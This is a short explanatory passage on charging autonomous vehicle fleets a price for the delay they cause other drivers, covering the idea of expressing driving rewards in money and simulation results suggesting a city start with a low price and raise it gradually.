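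A charge for delay would leave companies more freedom, because each could choose its own routes. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of a driving reward in money, so that designers don't have to invent weights. They point out that governments already do this for the risk of death, which the US Department of Transportation valued at $11.6 million per life in 2020. A city could price other people's time in the same way.

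Setting the price would be a political decision, but at least a visible one. In standard theory, the price should equal the full cost of the delay. But simulations of Ingolstadt and Provins suggest that if a fleet learns its routes by trial and error, the full price could leave traffic worse than a much lower price would. In that case, a city would do better to start low and raise the price only while other drivers' trips keep getting shorter.
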